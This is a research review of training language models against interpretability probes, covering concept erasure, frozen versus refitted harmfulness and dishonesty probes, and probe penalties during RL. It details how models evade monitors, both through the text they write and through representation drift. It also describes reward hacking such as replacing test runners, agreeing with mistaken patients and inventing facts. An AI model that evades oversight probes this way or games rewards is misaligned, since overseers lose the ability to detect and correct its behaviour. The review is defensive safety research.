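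| Model | No erasure | Random directions | Part-of-speech directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 |

Removing Pythia 12B's part-of-speech directions made it perform worse than a baseline that uses only token frequencies and scores 2.66. Removing random directions barely hurt its performance.

Removing other concepts reduces performance much less. When Belrose and colleagues removed gender from BERT's representations of short biographies, a logistic regression could predict gender no better than chance, but a classifier's accuracy at predicting profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%.

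It is hard to tell where deception falls between these cases. Deception probably matters for few words, whereas part of speech matters for almost every word. The language-model experiment also erased the concept at every layer and gave the models no chance to adapt, so the loss from evading a probe at a single layer during training should be smaller. But a model that has to keep a false story consistent may have to carry some record of what is false from layer to layer, which may not be necessary if it has only learned to give a particular false answer. Belrose and colleagues say their method still needs tests on concepts much narrower than part of speech.

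Models seem to have a lot of spare capacity. Ashkboos and colleagues compress models by rotating the residual stream so that its least important directions line up with individual coordinates, then deleting those coordinates. They removed up to 25% of the parameters of LLaMA-2 70B this way and kept 99% of its performance on standard tasks. This suggests that a large model could move one concept to a different direction without displacing anything important, though the experiments didn't test that.

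### What training finds

A harmless way to evade a probe matters only if gradient descent can reach it. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) gave early evidence that training can defeat a detector without removing the information it detects. They trained a small recurrent network, the encoder, to turn tweets into vectors and predict their sentiment. They trained a second network, the adversary, to predict the author's race from the same vectors, using labels inferred partly from dialect. The encoder received the adversary's gradient with the sign reversed, so it learned to make the adversary fail while the adversary kept learning. Both the adversary and the later test classifier had one hidden layer, which gave them more capacity than a linear probe.

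The data were balanced, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. After 50 passes through the data, the adversary did no better than that, at 49.0%. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the encoder and trained a new classifier with the same architecture on its vectors, which reached 56.0% on the same tweets and 59.7% on new ones. A classifier had reached 64.5% on vectors from an encoder trained without an adversary. The adversarially trained encoder had therefore removed some of the information and left the rest in a form that particular adversary could not use. Accuracy at predicting sentiment fell from 67.4% to 64.7%. In three other combinations of task and attribute, the new classifiers reached between 57.3% and 63.1%.

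*Adversarial removal of demographic attributes revisited* (Barrett, Kementchedjhieva, Elazar and colleagues, 2019) returned to the experiments in which the main task was to detect whether a tweet mentioned another user. The new classifier generalized poorly to other samples and other kinds of text, so part of the apparent leak was specific to the dataset. This doesn't directly contradict the 59.7% result on new tweets, which came from the sentiment model.

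Belrose and colleagues left open whether gradient descent would get around linear erasure by encoding a concept nonlinearly. Fel and colleagues study the question in networks small enough to analyse. Their simplest model is a linear encoder followed by a linear output layer. The inputs include an unwanted feature that helps with the task, and a fixed projection deletes the direction that encodes it. The encoder starts rebuilding the feature in other directions at the first training step, at a rate proportional to how strongly the model's errors correlate with the feature. If the feature doesn't help with the task, training creates no pressure to rebuild it.

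*Privacy-Preserving Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding with In-Loop Concept Erasure* (2026) describes a system for transmitting data without revealing a private attribute. A frozen eraser keeps deleting its original directions while the encoder learns to send private information through others. The system therefore refits the eraser every five passes through the data.

Nonlinear encodings take longer to develop. Fel and colleagues trained a small nonlinear network and refitted the projection at different intervals. With 20 or more steps between refits, the network had time to rebuild a linear encoding, and a linear probe could recover the feature with an R² of at least 0.90. With 10 or fewer steps, linear probes found almost nothing, but over thousands of steps the network came to rely on a nonlinear encoding. Its accuracy after a new erasure was 0.80, while a model without the feature could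 reach at most 0.652. The nonlinear encoding grew slowly because the later layer first had to learn to decode it. When Fel and colleagues removed that layer, leaving only a linear output, the encoding remained but accuracy fell to 0.50. These results come from a single run of a toy network, and the pressure came from a projection that deletes a direction rather than from a probe's loss.

Image classifiers also learn more slowly when they can't use class averages. Quirke and Belrose used LEACE to give every class in three image datasets the same average image, then trained several kinds of network on the result. All of them still learned, but they needed more data and ended with a higher loss. Making the networks wider than about 1,000 neurons didn't remove the difference. Adapting may be easier for language models, since they already have many useful features and only have to rearrange them.

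### Why the smallest move can cost the most

The worked example directly compares distance with lost computation. Each change below makes the frozen probe almost useless at its old threshold, although the last one makes every text score exactly zero.

| Change | Typical move, out of 64 | AUROC of the frozen probe | Loss of computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract 4 units along w | 4.0 | 0.998 | None if later weights compensate |
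| Quarter turn away from w | 3.5 | 0.5 | None if later weights compensate |
| Remove the component along w | 2.2 | 0.5 | The concept itself, unless it is also encoded elsewhere |

The smallest move that evades the probe deletes the difference between the two kinds of text, and later layers can't restore it if the activations contain no other trace. The quarter turn moves the activations farther but preserves the difference. A short distance to the boundary therefore shows only that a nearby activation would pass the probe. The model might not be able to perform its task with that activation, and training might not find weights that produce it, since the same weights process every text and the model can't choose each activation separately.

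A model can evade a frozen probe with a tiny change to its activations and little loss of computation, so the remaining obstacle is finding that change. The toy networks suggest that this is fairly easy when a concept only has to move to a new direction. Evading every linear probe at a layer also takes only a small change, but the model must then either do without the concept or learn to decode a nonlinear version of it. That could be difficult if the model uses the concept constantly. Evading several probes at once requires a separate calculation.

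Whether training leads the model to evade the probe or change its behaviour depends on which is easier. A KL penalty can make evasion the easier option. If the original model often lies and the penalty covers the prompts on which it does, the model is penalised for becoming honest, because that changes its outputs, but not for a compensated rotation, which leaves them unchanged.

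## What happens when training differentiates through the probe?

The post *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems will probably look like "training on interp"* (2026) predicts that training a model by differentiating through a probe will fail to change the model's behaviour. Its example is a probe for reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in a task's scoring. The behaviour probably depends on circuits throughout the model, while the probe reads a single direction, so it will be much easier for gradient descent to rotate one representation slightly than to change the circuits.

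*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* tested this kind of training in September 2026 with probes for harmfulness and dishonesty. The models evaded frozen harmfulness probes, much as the post predicts. But when the researchers refitted the probe after every training step, the models largely stopped giving harmful answers.

### The loss and its two terms

The researchers minimized

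L = L_probe + β · L_KL.

The probe term L_probe averages max(0, 1 + w·h + b) over the tokens of answers the model has just written. When a token's score, w·h + b, is above −1, the derivative of this max with respect to h is w, so training pushes a slightly harmful token as hard as a very harmful one.

The other term, L_KL, is the KL penalty. For each token it is the sum, over every possible next token x, of

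p₀(x) · log(p₀(x) / p(x)),

where p₀ is the original model's probability and p is the trained model's. The constant β sets the weight of this term, and the researchers used 4 for Llama and 16 for the other models. They computed the term only on answers to ordinary, harmless prompts. The loss therefore contains no direct penalty for answering harmful requests differently, which removes one reason to expect evasion instead of a change in behaviour.

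Sampling a word from the model's probabilities is not differentiable, so the gradient of the probe term is computed with the words of each answer fixed and changes only the model's activations on them. The harmfulness probe reads layer 19, so this gradient reaches only the weights up to that layer. The probe term can change what the model writes only if the later layers respond to the changed activations.

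### Models, data and benchmarks

For harmfulness, the researchers trained two models that readily answer harmful requests. One was Llama 3 8B Instruct, after they had used a tool called Heretic to remove the direction in its activations that produces refusals. The other was Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1, whose developer gave it no moderation mechanism. They fitted the probe on 1,500 completions from BeaverTails, a public dataset with safety labels. Training then ran for 50 steps, each with answers to 8 harmful and 8 harmless prompts, or 800 answers in all. It changed only LoRA adapters, which are small trainable matrices added to the model's fixed weights.

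In the dishonesty experiment, they trained Qwen3-14B, a reasoning model, for 30 steps. The probes read 16 of its layers instead of one, and the labelled examples came from a dataset in which models were instructed to deceive.

The researchers measured harmfulness with StrongREJECT, in which a language model rates from 0 to 1 how much usable help an answer gives to a harmful request. They scored answers to 100 requests from JailbreakBench throughout training and to 40 separate requests from ClearHarm at the end. For honesty, they used 100 questions from MASK, a test in which a model's belief is established before it is pressured to say something else. The honesty score is the share of answers under pressure that don't contradict the belief. Utility is the average accuracy on tests of general knowledge (MMLU), school mathematics (GSM8K) and following instructions (IFEval). From each harmfulness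 run, the researchers kept the checkpoint with the lowest JailbreakBench score among those with at least 95% of the original utility.

### Frozen and updated probes

With a frozen probe, the probe term fell to zero while the StrongREJECT score on JailbreakBench stayed above 0.40 for both models. The results on ClearHarm for a single linear probe were:

| Model | Direct request | Suffix attack | Prefill attack | Utility |
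|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, original | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.77 | 0.47 |
| Mistral, frozen probe | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| Mistral, updated probe | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.45 |
| Llama, refusals removed | 0.76 | 0.34 | 0.72 | 0.56 |
| Llama, frozen probe | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.55 |
| Llama, updated probe | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.54 |
| Standard Llama 3 8B Instruct | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.59 | 0.55 |

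Frozen probes reduced harmful answers somewhat, especially on Llama, but updated probes reduced them far more. The scores are noisy. The study reports 0.22 for the updated Llama checkpoint in one evaluation and 0.35 in a separate one on the same 40 requests. Average utility fell by about 0.02, but instruction-following accuracy fell by 0.06 on Mistral and 0.07 on Llama.

The updated Llama did much better than standard Llama 3 8B Instruct against a prefill attack, which makes the model continue from an opening that already agrees to help. The suffix attack, which adds an optimized string of tokens to the request, made both original models less harmful than a plain request did, so a low harmfulness score under this attack is weak evidence of robustness. The researchers also warn that neither attack was adapted to their training method, so the results do not establish that the models are secure.

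Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model to prefer one answer over another without a separate reward model. On Mistral, training on updated probes gave a better trade-off between safety and utility than DPO when both methods used the same 500 to 1,000 pairs of answers. With 5,000 pairs, the methods were about equal.

Qwen3-14B's honesty score rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with updated linear probes, with no loss of utility. Part of this gain is probably luck, because the researchers used the same 100 questions to choose the most honest checkpoint and to report its honesty. Each score has a standard error of about 0.05. If the 30 checkpoints had been equally honest and their errors independent, choosing the best would have added about 0.1. The real bias should be smaller, because neighbouring checkpoints are similar and answer the same questions. The honesty experiments also used only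 updated probes, so they do not show that refitting was necessary.

### Why refitting changes the result

When the probe was frozen, training shifted the activations for harmful and harmless texts together toward the safe side of the probe's boundary. Plots of the Llama run show this shift over the first five steps, by the end of which the probe no longer flagged any harmful completions. A new linear probe fitted after training could still separate the two classes just as well, with an AUROC of 0.90 at its best layer, compared with 0.89 before training.

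Refitting the probe cancels the benefit of such a shift. Suppose harmful texts score +2 on average and harmless ones −2. If training lowers every score by 3, harmful answers reach −1 and the probe term falls to zero. But the labelled texts have shifted as well, so refitting raises b by 3 and harmful answers score +2 again. A harmless answer scores −2 after the refit and adds nothing to the loss. Refitting can also cancel a rotation, by changing w.

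The weights of the updated probes turned by up to about 90 degrees during training, which the researchers interpret as the probes tracking a moving concept. The angle alone is weak evidence of how far the concept moved, because good probes for the same model can have very different weights. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, fitted ten probes to different samples from one dataset and found an average cosine similarity of 0.25, or an angle of about 76 degrees. The researchers in Zurich and Tübingen reused the same texts for every refit, which removes this source of variation but does not guarantee that only one direction fits those texts well.

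Refitting on the same texts also would not reveal whether a model had learned to represent its own harmful answers differently from the labelled ones. The large drop in StrongREJECT scores suggests that the models mostly did not do this within 50 steps.

### Linear or nonlinear, one probe or 16

The study compared four detectors: one linear probe, 16 linear probes, one nonlinear probe and 16 nonlinear probes. The nonlinear versions first compute features ReLU(Eh + e), which are linear scores with negative values set to zero, and then apply probe weights to them. The 16-probe detectors flag a token if any probe fires, and the loss sums the penalties from all 16.

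For harmfulness, all four detectors behaved similarly when frozen, and all four behaved similarly when updated. The study gives detailed ClearHarm results for the simplest and the most complex of them. These are the scores on direct requests, including a third version in which the researchers discarded the probe after each step and fitted a new one from scratch:

| Model and detector | Frozen | Updated | Refitted from scratch |
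|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, one linear probe | 0.61 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Mistral, 16 nonlinear probes | 0.67 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Llama, one linear probe | 0.53 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| Llama, 16 nonlinear probes | 0.63 | 0.05 | 0.22 |

Extra capacity did not protect a frozen detector. When the researchers updated the probes, the 16 nonlinear ones did better on both models, but on Llama they did worse when the researchers refitted from scratch. On Mistral, the researchers also varied the number of nonlinear probes from 1 to 64. The trade-offs between safety and utility overlapped, and only 64 probes did slightly better.

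For honesty, 16 linear probes scored highest, at 0.75, followed by 16 nonlinear probes at 0.70 and the single linear probe at 0.63. The extra probes may have helped by drawing a better boundary. But 16 penalties also give the probe term more weight relative to the KL term, so capacity may not be the whole explanation.

### What the models do instead of refusing

At the selected checkpoints for updated probes, explicit refusals made up at most 1% of the trained models' responses to harmful requests. Asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, the trained Llama said that a "bomb" in cooking is a very flavourful dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. Other answers, such as a program that calls functions that don't exist, looked compliant but had no usable content.

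The workshop version of the study, *Fine-tuning with Harmfulness Probes Leads to Natural Refusals* (2026), emphasizes these reinterpretations, along with answers that start enthusiastically and then change the subject. The September version suggests that "natural refusals" is too generous a description, because a large share of the responses, particularly from Mistral, are disrupted text, such as one sentence repeated over and over or a list of numbers with nothing after them. StrongREJECT gives such text a low score because the text doesn't help anyone do harm, and the utility tests don't detect the problem because they use harmless prompts.

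This follows from the loss, which penalizes activations that the probe classifies as harmful but does not measure whether the answer is good. A polite refusal, a recipe and a string of digits can all reduce the loss to zero.

A model that answers a bomb request with a food recipe may have detected the harm and avoided it, or training may have pushed its activations so far toward "harmless" that its later layers continue as if the request had been about food. In one such recipe, a newly fitted probe gave its highest scores to the word "bomb", so the model still represents something harmful about the word, but that representation may not influence the answer. Another response opened by calling a request for a guide to manipulating someone into suicide a wonderful topic, then gave advice on supporting a suicidal person. A model that had detected the harm and avoided it would be unlikely to begin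 that way. A researcher could test the two explanations by removing the harmfulness information from the trained model's activations and checking whether the harmful answers return.

The new behaviour also disappears easily. The researchers took the Llama trained on 16 updated nonlinear probes and trained it further on 400 harmless conversations. Its StrongREJECT score rose from 0.09 to 0.83, while the standard Llama 3 8B Instruct stayed at 0.12 after the same training. They suggest, but did not test, that the further training overrode a small update to a model that was still harmful underneath.

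Removing the refusal direction again with Heretic changed the updated models' scores by only −0.03 to +0.07, while the same procedure raised standard Llama's score from 0.09 to 0.76. But Heretic searches for the edit that leaves the fewest refusals, and the updated models had hardly any refusals to remove.

The honesty training produced coherent answers. When a user demanded an article proving that *Tyrannosaurus rex* never existed, the original Qwen3-14B wrote one with invented whistleblowers. The trained model replied that the animal was real and described the fossil evidence. One reason the results differed from those of the Llama experiment may be that the original Qwen model could already answer honestly when not pressured, whereas the Llama experiment began by removing the model's ability to refuse.

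### Toxicity: a probe in the loss or in the labels

Wehner and Fritz had included a frozen probe in the training loss a year earlier. They used a Gemma-3-1B model without alignment training and asked it to respond to toxic comments from an online discussion dataset. A separate text classifier labelled the responses as toxic or not. They averaged the activations at layer 20 over each response and fitted every probe to 500 of these averages.

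In one experiment, they trained the model to predict 10,000 comments from the dataset, with the loss

L = L_LM + λ · p(h).

Here L_LM is the ordinary prediction loss, p(h) is the probe's estimated probability of toxicity, and λ was 1. In another, they used DPO. The model generated five responses to each prompt and was trained to prefer the one with the lowest probe score over the one with the highest. The probe supplied only the labels, so no gradient passed through it. For comparison, they also ran DPO with labels from the text classifier.

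The evaluation after training covered the probes used in training, two held-out probes fitted before training, and two new probes fitted to the trained model.

| Training | Toxic responses | AUROC, training probes | AUROC, held-out probes | AUROC, new probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 38% | 0.974 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| Prediction, one probe in the loss | 35% | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 |
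| Prediction, ten probes in the loss | 35% | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.957 |
| DPO, labels from text classifier | 11% | – | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| DPO, labels from one probe | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| DPO, labels from ten probes | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |

The original model gave toxic responses 22% to 23% of the time, so putting a probe in the loss made almost no difference. The drop from 38% to 35% is three responses out of 100, from a single training run. Raising λ as high as 1,000 brought no consistent improvement. With ten probes in rotation, toxicity ranged from 32% to 37%, compared with 40% without a probe in the same experiment.

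The design may explain the weak result. The prediction loss trained the model to reproduce toxic comments, while the probe term penalized activations that looked toxic to the probe. A model could satisfy both only by evading the probe, that is, by predicting toxic text while its activations looked harmless. The Zurich and Tübingen loss, by contrast, had no term that rewarded harmful answers.

AUROC fell only slightly for the probes in the loss. Wehner and Fritz think that training lowered the scores of toxic and non-toxic responses together, so a lower threshold would restore much of the accuracy. The same kind of shift defeated the frozen harmfulness probes.

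DPO with probe labels reduced toxicity by more than a third and left toxicity easy to detect. New probes worked worse after DPO with labels from the text classifier, even though the classifier never used the model's activations. Wehner and Fritz suggest that learning preferences from a probe encourages the model to keep the features that the probe uses. Alternatively, the classifier-trained model gave the fewest toxic responses, which may have been too few to fit and test a new probe well. Wehner and Fritz call their results noisy and could not determine whether DPO had removed toxic reasoning or only toxic outputs.

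### Does refitting train away the ability to probe?

Refitting makes probe training more effective, but it might also damage monitoring more. *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (Byrnes, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's general argument: "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." Byrnes agrees that straightforward versions of such training are almost certainly a bad idea for language models.

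In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, defends research on this kind of training but worries more about probes that developers regularly refit than about frozen ones. Nanda expects that after training against a frozen probe, a developer can probably fit another one that works. Refitting every 100 steps seems likely to produce models whose representations no probe can easily read, though Nanda concedes that it would probably make the training work better. Nanda presents these views as intuitions that need testing.

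A reader objected that a model under this pressure can change its behaviour, change its representation in a way that a new linear probe can still detect, or change it in a way that no linear probe can detect. The reader argued that seeing a model do the second is no reason to expect the third. Nanda replied that continued refitting applies much more optimization pressure to "the property of being probeable" and will eventually destroy it.

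For frozen probes, both experiments support Nanda's expectation that a new probe will work. For refitted probes, the September study found much less damage than Nanda feared. New linear probes, tested on 250 held-out texts per class, had the following AUROC at their best layer:

| Training | Mistral, harmfulness | Llama, harmfulness | Qwen3-14B, dishonesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
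| One linear probe, updated | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| 16 nonlinear probes, updated | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.99 |

The declines of 0.02 and 0.03 after training on 16 nonlinear probes are one to two times the standard error of a single AUROC (about 0.015), so they could be partly chance. Training on frozen versions of that detector produced the same declines, so refitting is unlikely to be the cause. On other datasets, the largest drop was for Mistral, from 0.97 to 0.91 on the prompts used in training. A probe for dishonesty transferred poorly to MASK even before training, with an AUROC of 0.73, and scored 0.69 to 0.72 afterwards. A probe that scores well on its fitting data may therefore not be a usable lie detector on other data, with or without this training.

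One result suggests Nanda may be right. When the researchers refitted the probe from scratch after every step, some later layers became harder to probe. The workshop version had reported that a new probe still separated the classes at every layer.

These tests also applied little of the pressure Nanda describes. Training lasted at most 50 steps, and the labelled harmful texts never entered the model's loss. The loss penalized the model for writing answers that look harmful but did not reward it for making harmful and harmless texts indistinguishable. Once the model wrote harmless answers, most of the pressure disappeared, and it could still represent harmful and harmless texts differently.

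Other experiments have directly rewarded models for making classes indistinguishable, and this removed some of the information. In Elazar and Goldberg's tweet experiments, after a model was trained against an adversary that kept learning, a new classifier recovered the tweet author's race less accurately, but still better than chance. Periodically resetting the adversary's weights worked no better than their other ways of strengthening it. *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026) likewise finds that a new logistic regression can recover attributes that adversarial training was meant to hide, but usually less accurately as that training gets stronger. In Fel and colleagues' toy networks, refitting the probe frequently during training left almost no information that a linear probe could recover.

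A commenter on Byrnes's post proposes refitting the probe in a way that lets the gradient also pass through the fitting procedure. With ordinary refitting, each gradient is computed with the current probe held fixed, so every step still pushes the activations toward a uniform shift that the next refit will cancel. If the gradient accounted for the refit, such a shift would bring no expected benefit, and training would not push toward it. The commenter acknowledges that the model could still switch to a nonlinear encoding but doubts that it would, because it would have to learn that encoding from scratch.

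The pressure to evade the probe depends on what else the loss rewards. Nanda points out that gradient descent generally takes the easiest route, so a probe only has to be harder to evade than the desired behaviour is to learn. The models in Zurich and Tübingen lost almost nothing by giving up harmful answers. A model that earns reward by cheating would lose that reward if it stopped, so the pressure on its representations could last much longer than 50 steps.

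## What changes when the probe score is only a reward?

During reinforcement learning, language models often learn to exploit scoring flaws that let them earn reward without doing the task. Developers can penalize outputs that a probe flags, without differentiating through the probe. Researchers disagree about how much avoiding differentiation protects the probe. A short derivation settles part of the disagreement, and experiments from 2026 provide evidence about the rest.

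### The two terms of the gradient

Let π(x) be the probability that a model with weights θ writes the text x, and let R(x, θ) be the reward for that text. If a probe contributes to the reward, R depends on the weights as well as the text, because the weights produce the activations that the probe reads. For example,

R(x, θ) = task(x) − λ·(w·h(x, θ) + b),

where task(x) is the ordinary reward, h(x, θ) is the activation on that text, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The average reward is the sum of π(x)·R(x, θ) over all possible texts. Both factors depend on θ, so the product rule gives two sums, Σ R·∇π and Σ π·∇R, where ∇ means the derivative with respect to the weights. Since ∇π = π·∇log π, the full gradient is

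E[R·∇log π] + E[∇R],

where E is the average over texts that the model writes. Schulman, Heess and colleagues (2015), in *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs*, derive this formula for any system whose parameters affect both what it samples and how much each sample costs.

E[R·∇log π] is the text term, which makes texts with high rewards more likely. E[∇R] is the activation term. With a linear probe, it equals −λ times the average derivative of w·h, so it lowers a text's probe score without changing the text. *Credit Assignment Techniques in Stochastic Computation Graphs* (2019) interprets the two terms in the same way, as reinforcement of good samples and the direct influence of the parameters on the cost.

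Policy-gradient methods, which developers use for nearly all reinforcement learning on language models, compute only the text term because they treat the reward as a number attached to a finished text. This is correct when the reward comes from outside the model, such as from a software test, because the activation term is then zero. When the reward comes from a probe on the model being trained, the activation term generally isn't zero, but these methods still leave it out.

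A toy model shows what this removes. Suppose training can adjust only two numbers. One is p, the share of answers that are lies. The other is a, a shift of every activation against w, which later weights undo so that it never affects the text. Lies score 2 − a, honest answers score −2 − a, and a lie earns T more task reward than an honest answer. The average reward is then

p·T − λ·(4p − 2 − a),

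up to a constant. Its derivative with respect to a is λ, and all of that comes from the activation term. Direct gradient pressure would therefore keep increasing a for as long as training lasted. A policy gradient would never change a, because a doesn't affect the probability of any text. It would change only p, and it would reduce lying if 4λ is greater than T. The rotations that leave a transformer's outputs unchanged are like a in this respect, since the text term gives training no reason to prefer one rotation over another.

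The activation term is missing because all the outputs in a batch come from the same weights. The algorithm can compare a text that scored well with one that scored badly, but it never compares two different scores for the same text. Methods that try several versions of the weights and favour the one with the highest reward do make that comparison, so they would bring the activation term back.

### Changes in activations as a side effect

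In a real model, the weights that determine the text also determine the activations. Suppose a training step makes a sampled text y more likely. It changes the weights by η·A·∇log π(y), where η is the step size and A is the amount by which the reward for y exceeded the average. The probe score s of any other text x then changes by about

η · A · (∇s(x)·∇log π(y)).

The sign depends on whether the weight changes that make y more likely also lower the score of x. If the two gradients are unrelated, these effects will tend to cancel over many steps. But they may well be related. For example, if training makes lies more common partly by weakening the model's internal distinction between lies and honest answers, the probe's score on lies would also fall, even though no part of the algorithm is designed to lower it.

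Such a change can also make lies more common later in training, because lies that score lower on the probe lose less reward while the text term still favors them.

### Running the probe on a frozen copy

A developer can break this feedback loop by running the probe on a copy of the original model, with weights θ₀ that never change. The model in training writes the text, the copy reads it, and the reward is

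R(x) = task(x) − λ·(w·h(x, θ₀) + b).

The weights being trained don't appear in this formula, so ∇R = 0 and the gradient consists only of the text term. Changes in the trained model's activations can't change the reward for a given text. Prasad and colleagues used a frozen copy for this purpose in their work on hallucinations.

Even with a frozen copy, the model can still learn to write lies that the probe scores as honest. Training can also change the model's own activations as a side effect, so a probe that remains accurate on the copy may fail on the trained model. The developer could keep using the copy as a monitor after deployment, but it would have to process every text a second time, which takes far more compute than the probe alone. The copy may also lack knowledge that the trained model has since acquired, so it might not represent a false statement as a lie.

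### Is reward pressure different in kind, or only slower?

Those who think reward pressure is different in kind point to the missing activation term. They expect any evasion to appear mainly in what the model writes, where people and other monitors can look for it, and they expect activations to change only as a by-product.

Critics reply that reinforcement learning exists to optimize quantities that have no usable gradient. If lying undetected earns the most reward, the model should eventually learn to do it, just more slowly than it would with a gradient. One critic imagines a probe so good that only one output in 10,000 is an undetected lie. A run of 400 steps with 256 outputs each would still produce about ten such lies, and training would reinforce every one that earned an above-average reward. The critic adds that slower training removes detected lies more slowly, which gives the model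 more time to produce undetected ones by chance.

This argument is persuasive for evasion through text. It is weaker for evasion through activations, because the usual guarantees for policy gradients assume that the reward depends on what the model does and not directly on its weights. When a probe reads the activations of the model being trained, the reward does depend directly on the weights, so the algorithm isn't following the gradient of the average reward and isn't guaranteed to reach the same optimum. In the toy model, *a* keeps its initial value however long training runs.

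In the discussion under *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, Nanda considers putting a probe in the reward less worrying than putting it in the loss, but thinks doing so could still break the probe. One reader guessed that reinforcement learning would be worse, because it would find evasions that work against many probes, while a gradient through one probe mostly defeats that probe. Nanda replied that a typical reward model is close to a linear probe on the last layer, and that training against reward models doesn't seem to have harmed interpretability. But a reward model is usually a separate network with fixed weights. It resembles a probe on a frozen copy of the model, so past experience with reward models is weak evidence about probes that read the model being trained.

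### Three environments in which a small model learns to cheat

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) ran the most detailed test in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*. They built three environments in which Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, learns to exploit flaws in the reward without being prompted or previously trained to do so.

| Environment | What earns reward | How the model can cheat |
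|---|---|---|
| Coding | Passing the tests for a programming problem | Replacing the function that runs the tests |
| Medical chat | Matching a physician's answer, or half as much for agreeing with the patient when wrong | Agreeing with a patient's mistaken diagnosis |
| Biographies | Correctness, quality and detail, with detail counting double | Inventing facts |

Wong and colleagues trained the model with GRPO, a policy-gradient method. At each step, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 16 prompts, and GRPO compared each answer's reward with the average for its prompt. The model answered without writing out its reasoning first. Training lasted 400 steps, or 200 for biographies, and they repeated each experiment with ten random seeds. They counted a coding run as hacked if cheating answers outnumbered correct ones, or if the share of correct answers fell below half its starting level. Without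 a monitor, all the coding runs on the standard problems ended up hacked.

Wong and colleagues used a probe with more capacity than a linear one. It passed each token's activation through a small nonlinear layer with 100 units, then used an attention head to combine the results into one score between 0 and 1. They chose this design after early trials with logistic-regression probes that averaged over tokens or read only the last one. Those probes were so sensitive to answer length that the model evaded them easily. A plain linear probe may therefore fail faster than the main results suggest.

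In the coding environment, the researchers first used a deception probe fitted to unrelated data. It read layer 22 of 36 in the model being trained, not in a frozen copy, so the model could evade it by either route. Each answer the probe flagged lost as much reward as a correct solution earns. Most runs still ended in reward hacking, and the trained models solved slightly fewer problems than the original model.

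### Evasion in the text came before evasion in the activations

Wong and colleagues separate two kinds of evasion by running the same answers through both the original and the trained model. In semantic evasion, the trained model writes answers that the probe misjudges, giving them low scores even on the original model's activations. In representation evasion, the same answer scores lower on the trained model's activations than on the original's. They measure representation evasion with representation drift, which is the trained model's probe score on a text minus the original model's score on it.

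In all the runs with a probe penalty, semantic evasion appeared first, and representation drift followed only after cheating had become the dominant behaviour. Evaluating only the finished model would have missed this order. The drift was largest at the monitored layer. Other probes fitted to the same data showed some drift at layer 18, none at layer 9, and slightly positive drift at layers 27 and 35.

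This order fits the derivation reasonably well, since the text term acts directly and any change in activations is a by-product. Wong and colleagues draw the stronger conclusion that an ordinary reward penalty is enough to teach a model to evade a probe through its representations.

They also fitted a probe to examples of the cheating itself, taken from three earlier runs without a monitor. On held-out examples, this new probe had an AUROC of 0.983, compared with 0.84 for the deception probe. They then used the new probe as a penalty in reruns with the same three seeds and in runs with seven new ones. The seed mainly determines the order of the training problems.

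| Probe used as a penalty | Average drift | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating probe, same three seeds | 0.0 | −0.01 to 0.01 |
| Deception probe | −0.24 | −0.37 to −0.12 |
| Cheating probe, seven new seeds | −0.32 | −0.36 to −0.27 |

The cheating probe suppressed hacking on both the old and the new seeds, but on the new seeds it produced at least as much drift as the deception probe. Wong and colleagues conclude that a probe has to match a particular run very closely to avoid drift altogether, which would be impractical for a large training run. The comparison is imperfect because, according to the paper's appendix, the runs with the cheating probe used an easier mix of problems, which overlapped with the problems used to create the probe's training data.

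In another run, the deception probe deteriorated even though the model never began to cheat. The researchers set the probe's threshold low, so at first it flagged about 60% of answers, all of them false alarms. By the end of training it flagged almost nothing, and the average drift was −0.2. Its recall on a separate set of cheating answers had fallen from 89% to 48%. A lower threshold might have recovered some of that loss, but a developer who looked only at the model's answers would have had no reason to lower it.

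### Monitors with random errors

To test whether evasion or inaccuracy caused the failures, Wong and colleagues simulated monitors by randomly flipping enough of the true labels to leave 90%, 70% or 50% correct. No style of answer is more likely than another to pass such a monitor, so the model has nothing to exploit. The simulated monitors with 90% and 70% accuracy did as well as or better than real probes and language-model judges of equal or higher accuracy.

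The rewards in the coding environment help explain this. Code that runs earns 0.5, passing the tests earns another 3, and a flag subtracts 3. When cheating usually starts to rise quickly, the model solves about 35% of problems honestly. Under the 90% monitor, Wong and colleagues calculate that a cheating answer earns 0.8 on average and an honest attempt about 1.25. The other rows below use the same arithmetic, with the deception probe's recall of 51% and false-positive rate of 9.6% on labelled coding answers.

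| Monitor | Average reward for cheating | Average reward for an honest attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated, 90% accurate | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| Simulated, 70% accurate | 1.40 | 0.65 |
| Deception probe | 1.97 | 1.26 |
| Deception probe, double penalty | 0.44 | 0.97 |

Under the standard penalty, cheating earned more reward than honest work even before the model had learned to evade the deception probe, so the probe failed partly because of low recall, not only because of Goodhart's law. But accuracy doesn't fully explain the failure, because the 70% monitor leaves cheating with about the same advantage and suppressed it at least as well as the deception probe did. A real probe's mistakes depend on what the answer looks like, so training can select for answers that trigger them.

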